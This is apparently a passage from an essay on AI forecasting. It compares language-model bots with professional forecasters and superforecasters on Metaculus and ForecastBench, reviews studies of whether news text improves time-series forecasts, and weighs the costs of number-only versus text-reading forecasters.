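|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | 11.3 points |
| October–December 2024 | 8.9 points |
| January–March 2025 | 17.7 points |
| April–June 2025 | 20.0 points |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 points |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 points |

The summer gap is so small that chance could easily explain it. But four of the ten professionals each beat every bot, and a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, so only the better bots are close to expert level.

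The Metaculus Cup is open to both people and bots. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August 2026 a bot called laertes led the summer contest and AI agents held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but a year earlier he had argued that language models could not match the best people. When the contest ended in September, AI systems held the top two places, the first time one had won. The Cup's questions have covered subjects such as Ethiopian election results and the Pope's travels, which a model that doesn't use text could hardly address.

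ForecastBench, another benchmark, has two kinds of question. *Dataset* questions come from time series such as share prices and economic statistics, while *market* questions come from prediction websites and often concern one-off events. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that in May AI systems had matched *superforecasters*, people with exceptional forecasting records, on dataset questions. It also reported that a system from Cassi AI had since ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, the first named entrant to do so. The comparison is indirect because the superforecasters last took part in 2024, so the institute had to extrapolate from their earlier results.

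Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim of parity. The company, which sells superforecasters' predictions, says that language models have not equalled them in its work for clients, though it admits the sample is small. It also argues that an AI system anchored to market prices will move whenever the market does. In its example, markets reacted to news although the US Federal Reserve had given no signal, and superforecasters were right to barely change their forecast about the Fed. This is a good reason not to treat a system that follows the market as a good judge of policymakers. Good Judgment adds that Metaculus's professionals have always won by a large margin, but that was not true of either season in 2026.

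Success on these questions does not show how detailed a system's models of people are. Suppose the question is whether a certain president will leave office within six months, and 5% of presidents do so in a typical six months. A forecaster who answers 5% is using only a level-1 model, though choosing the right comparison group took some knowledge. Doing better might require knowing what the president's rivals want and what they think they can get away with. Systems may also have caught up on dataset questions first because looking up data and calculating past rates works well on them.

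### What text adds to a series

The best way to measure the value of text is to forecast the same series with and without it. *Context is Key* (Williams, Ashok et al., 2024) is a benchmark of 71 forecasting tasks, each with a short text containing information essential to the forecast. In one task, the text describes a two-hour heatwave during which people will use four times as much electricity as usual. A large language model given these texts did better overall than models given only numbers, but language models also made some very large errors.

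Such a result is almost guaranteed when the text contains part of the answer. The heatwave text includes how people will respond, so the forecaster only has to multiply by four. The human decision is a scenario input, written in words instead of numbers. In a harder test, the text would include only the heatwave, and the forecaster would have to estimate how many people would switch on their air conditioning, though even that might require only a response function.

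In *From News to Forecast* (2024), Xinlei Wang and colleagues trained a language model to forecast traffic, exchange rates, Bitcoin prices and electricity demand from past values and real news. Other AI agents selected the news and revised their selection rules after examining forecasting errors. The selected news improved the forecasts, but irrelevant news could make them worse, and most news is irrelevant to a given road or currency.

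In other studies, the gains from text depend on the kind of series. News and event descriptions reduced errors in electricity forecasts by about 3–11%, but company news helped predict share prices only before the market opened. *Does Multimodality Lead to Better Time Series Forecasting?*, a 2025 comparison, found that methods combining text with numbers often failed to beat the best number-only models. Text was more useful when the numerical model was weak or the text contained information that the series did not.

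Training on language also seems to add little when the input contains no text. In *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, Mingtian Tan and colleagues examined three methods that pass numerical series through a language model. When they removed the language model or replaced it with a simple layer, the forecasts were usually as good or better. Whatever the language models had learned about people did not help them forecast the series.

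Football results depend on a few named people, and both text-trained and numerical forecasters have tried to predict them. *AI and Humans Duel to Predict World Cup Outcomes*, in The Scientist, reports that researchers at Trinity College Dublin scored forecasts of 2026 World Cup matches against betting odds. Partway through the tournament, language-model agents averaged 158 points below the odds and people 725 points below. Conventional statistical models, which use figures about teams and matches, were 2,322 points below. News such as a striker's injury might explain part of the gap between the agents and the statistical models. But odds and expert predictions are easy to find online, so agents able to search could have scored well by repeating them.

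Average errors can greatly understate the value of text. Suppose a forecast for a metro station misses by 1,000 passengers on ordinary days and by 6,000 on the 2% of days when there is a concert nearby. If reading the concert listings reduced the error on those days to 1,000, the average error would fall by 9%, from 1,100 to 1,000, and the average squared error would fall by 41%. A station manager who needs extra staff seven nights a year might care mostly about the errors on those nights. But a number-only model could also use the concert dates if the manager entered them in a spreadsheet.

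### Competition and cost

One view is that competition will favour forecasters that model people, because any firm that leaves out useful information will lose to one that includes it. This is most plausible for elections, government policy, strikes, company decisions and financial markets, where a few people's choices can decide the outcome and a small advantage can be worth a lot of money. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* relays company founders' claims that their AI forecasters make money in markets, but these claims are weak evidence because founders whose systems lost money have less reason to talk about it.

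The opposing view is that most industrial forecasting can remain number-only with little loss of accuracy. Stock control, server loads, car parks and ordinary electricity demand all involve large numbers of repeated forecasts over short horizons, and the latest measurements already reflect much of what people are doing. Number-only models also need little computing power. Chronos-2 has 120 million parameters, and Qiao and colleagues ran all 12 of their models on a single consumer graphics card. The Walmart competition had 30,490 combinations of product and shop. If a language-model agent charged ten cents to research each one, forecasting them every day would cost about $1.1 million a year, and in most cases the agent would find no relevant news.

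The evidence favours number-only models for this routine work and forecasters that can read text for one-off decisions. But a company might buy one system for all its forecasts because that is simpler, even if text improves only a few of them. This could be a language-model agent that runs a number-only model as a tool, checks the news for anything unusual and adjusts the result. The agent would then contain detailed models of people, although most of its predictions would not require them.

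Removing text doesn't remove all human models either. A number-only model trained on thousands of series with five busy days and two quiet ones can learn to expect that pattern in a new series, which is a level-1 model of the working week. If it receives prices alongside sales, it can estimate how customers respond to a discount, which is level 2. More detailed records could let it model people in more depth. The chess model that estimated players' skill learned only from lists of moves, and the transformer that inferred the mix of traders in a simulated market received only their orders. Developers who want to keep a forecaster's human models simple therefore also need to consider whether its data describe groups of people or record what each person did.
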